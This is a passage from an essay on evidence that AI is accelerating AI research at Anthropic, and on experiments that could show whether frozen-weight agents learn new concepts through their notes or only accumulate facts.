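AI seems to be speeding up AI progress considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution. Greenblatt, whose ARC experiment opened this debate in 2024, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

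This supports the view that a frozen model can do most of the research needed to build its successor. Much of that research consists of trying known techniques in new combinations and measuring what happens, so doing it doesn't show that the models form new concepts. At least part of the rise from under 1% to 26% must have come from replacing one frozen model with a better one, because Anthropic released several new models in those months.

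Settling more than this would require knowing whether Claude chose the directions or carried out other people's plans, which outsiders can't currently find out. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to weigh it.

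Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens while each model's weights stay fixed in use, it still won't show whether the models needed new concepts or the field had plenty of easier improvements left to find, as Byrnes's critic expects.

### Agents that improve through their notes

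Proofs and time horizons show what a model can do at one moment, but not whether it can get better over time, as learning on the job requires. A model with frozen weights can improve only through what it writes down.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents improved a great deal even when they kept only transcripts of their successes. But each agent was given at most 44 tasks, and Byrnes has never denied that notes help with information.

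Over a longer period, the shape of the improvement would be more revealing than its size. Suppose that a job involves 200 facts about the employer, that each task depends on ten of them chosen at random, and that the agent notes down every fact it meets. After *n* tasks it has recorded a share of about

1 − (1 − 10/200)<sup>*n*</sup>

of them. That is 64% after 20 tasks, 92% after 50 and over 99% after 100. An agent that only collected facts would improve quickly for a few weeks and then level off, and a short study would catch it while it was still rising. An agent that built new understanding could keep improving after it had all the facts, because each idea would make the next one easier to reach.

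Levelling off alone would not prove Byrnes right, since a person who has mastered a simple job also stops improving. The test needs a job with more to learn after the first hundred tasks. Programming for a company whose product keeps changing might work, or research in a field that grows as the agent works on it. A human newcomer should do the same job for comparison, and the developers would have to keep the model's weights fixed, or improvements from a new release would look like learning.

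Experimenters can also test a frozen agent in a way they cannot test a person. Everything the agent has learned is in its notes, so a fresh copy given those notes should immediately perform as well as the experienced agent. Experimenters could then remove the notes one at a time to see which ones the performance depends on. If most of the benefit came from lists of file locations and preferences, the agent would only have gathered information. But suppose the benefit came from a few pages explaining an idea the model had not met in training, and removing them made the copy fail on problems the pages do not cover. Text would then be doing what Byrnes says only changed weights can do.
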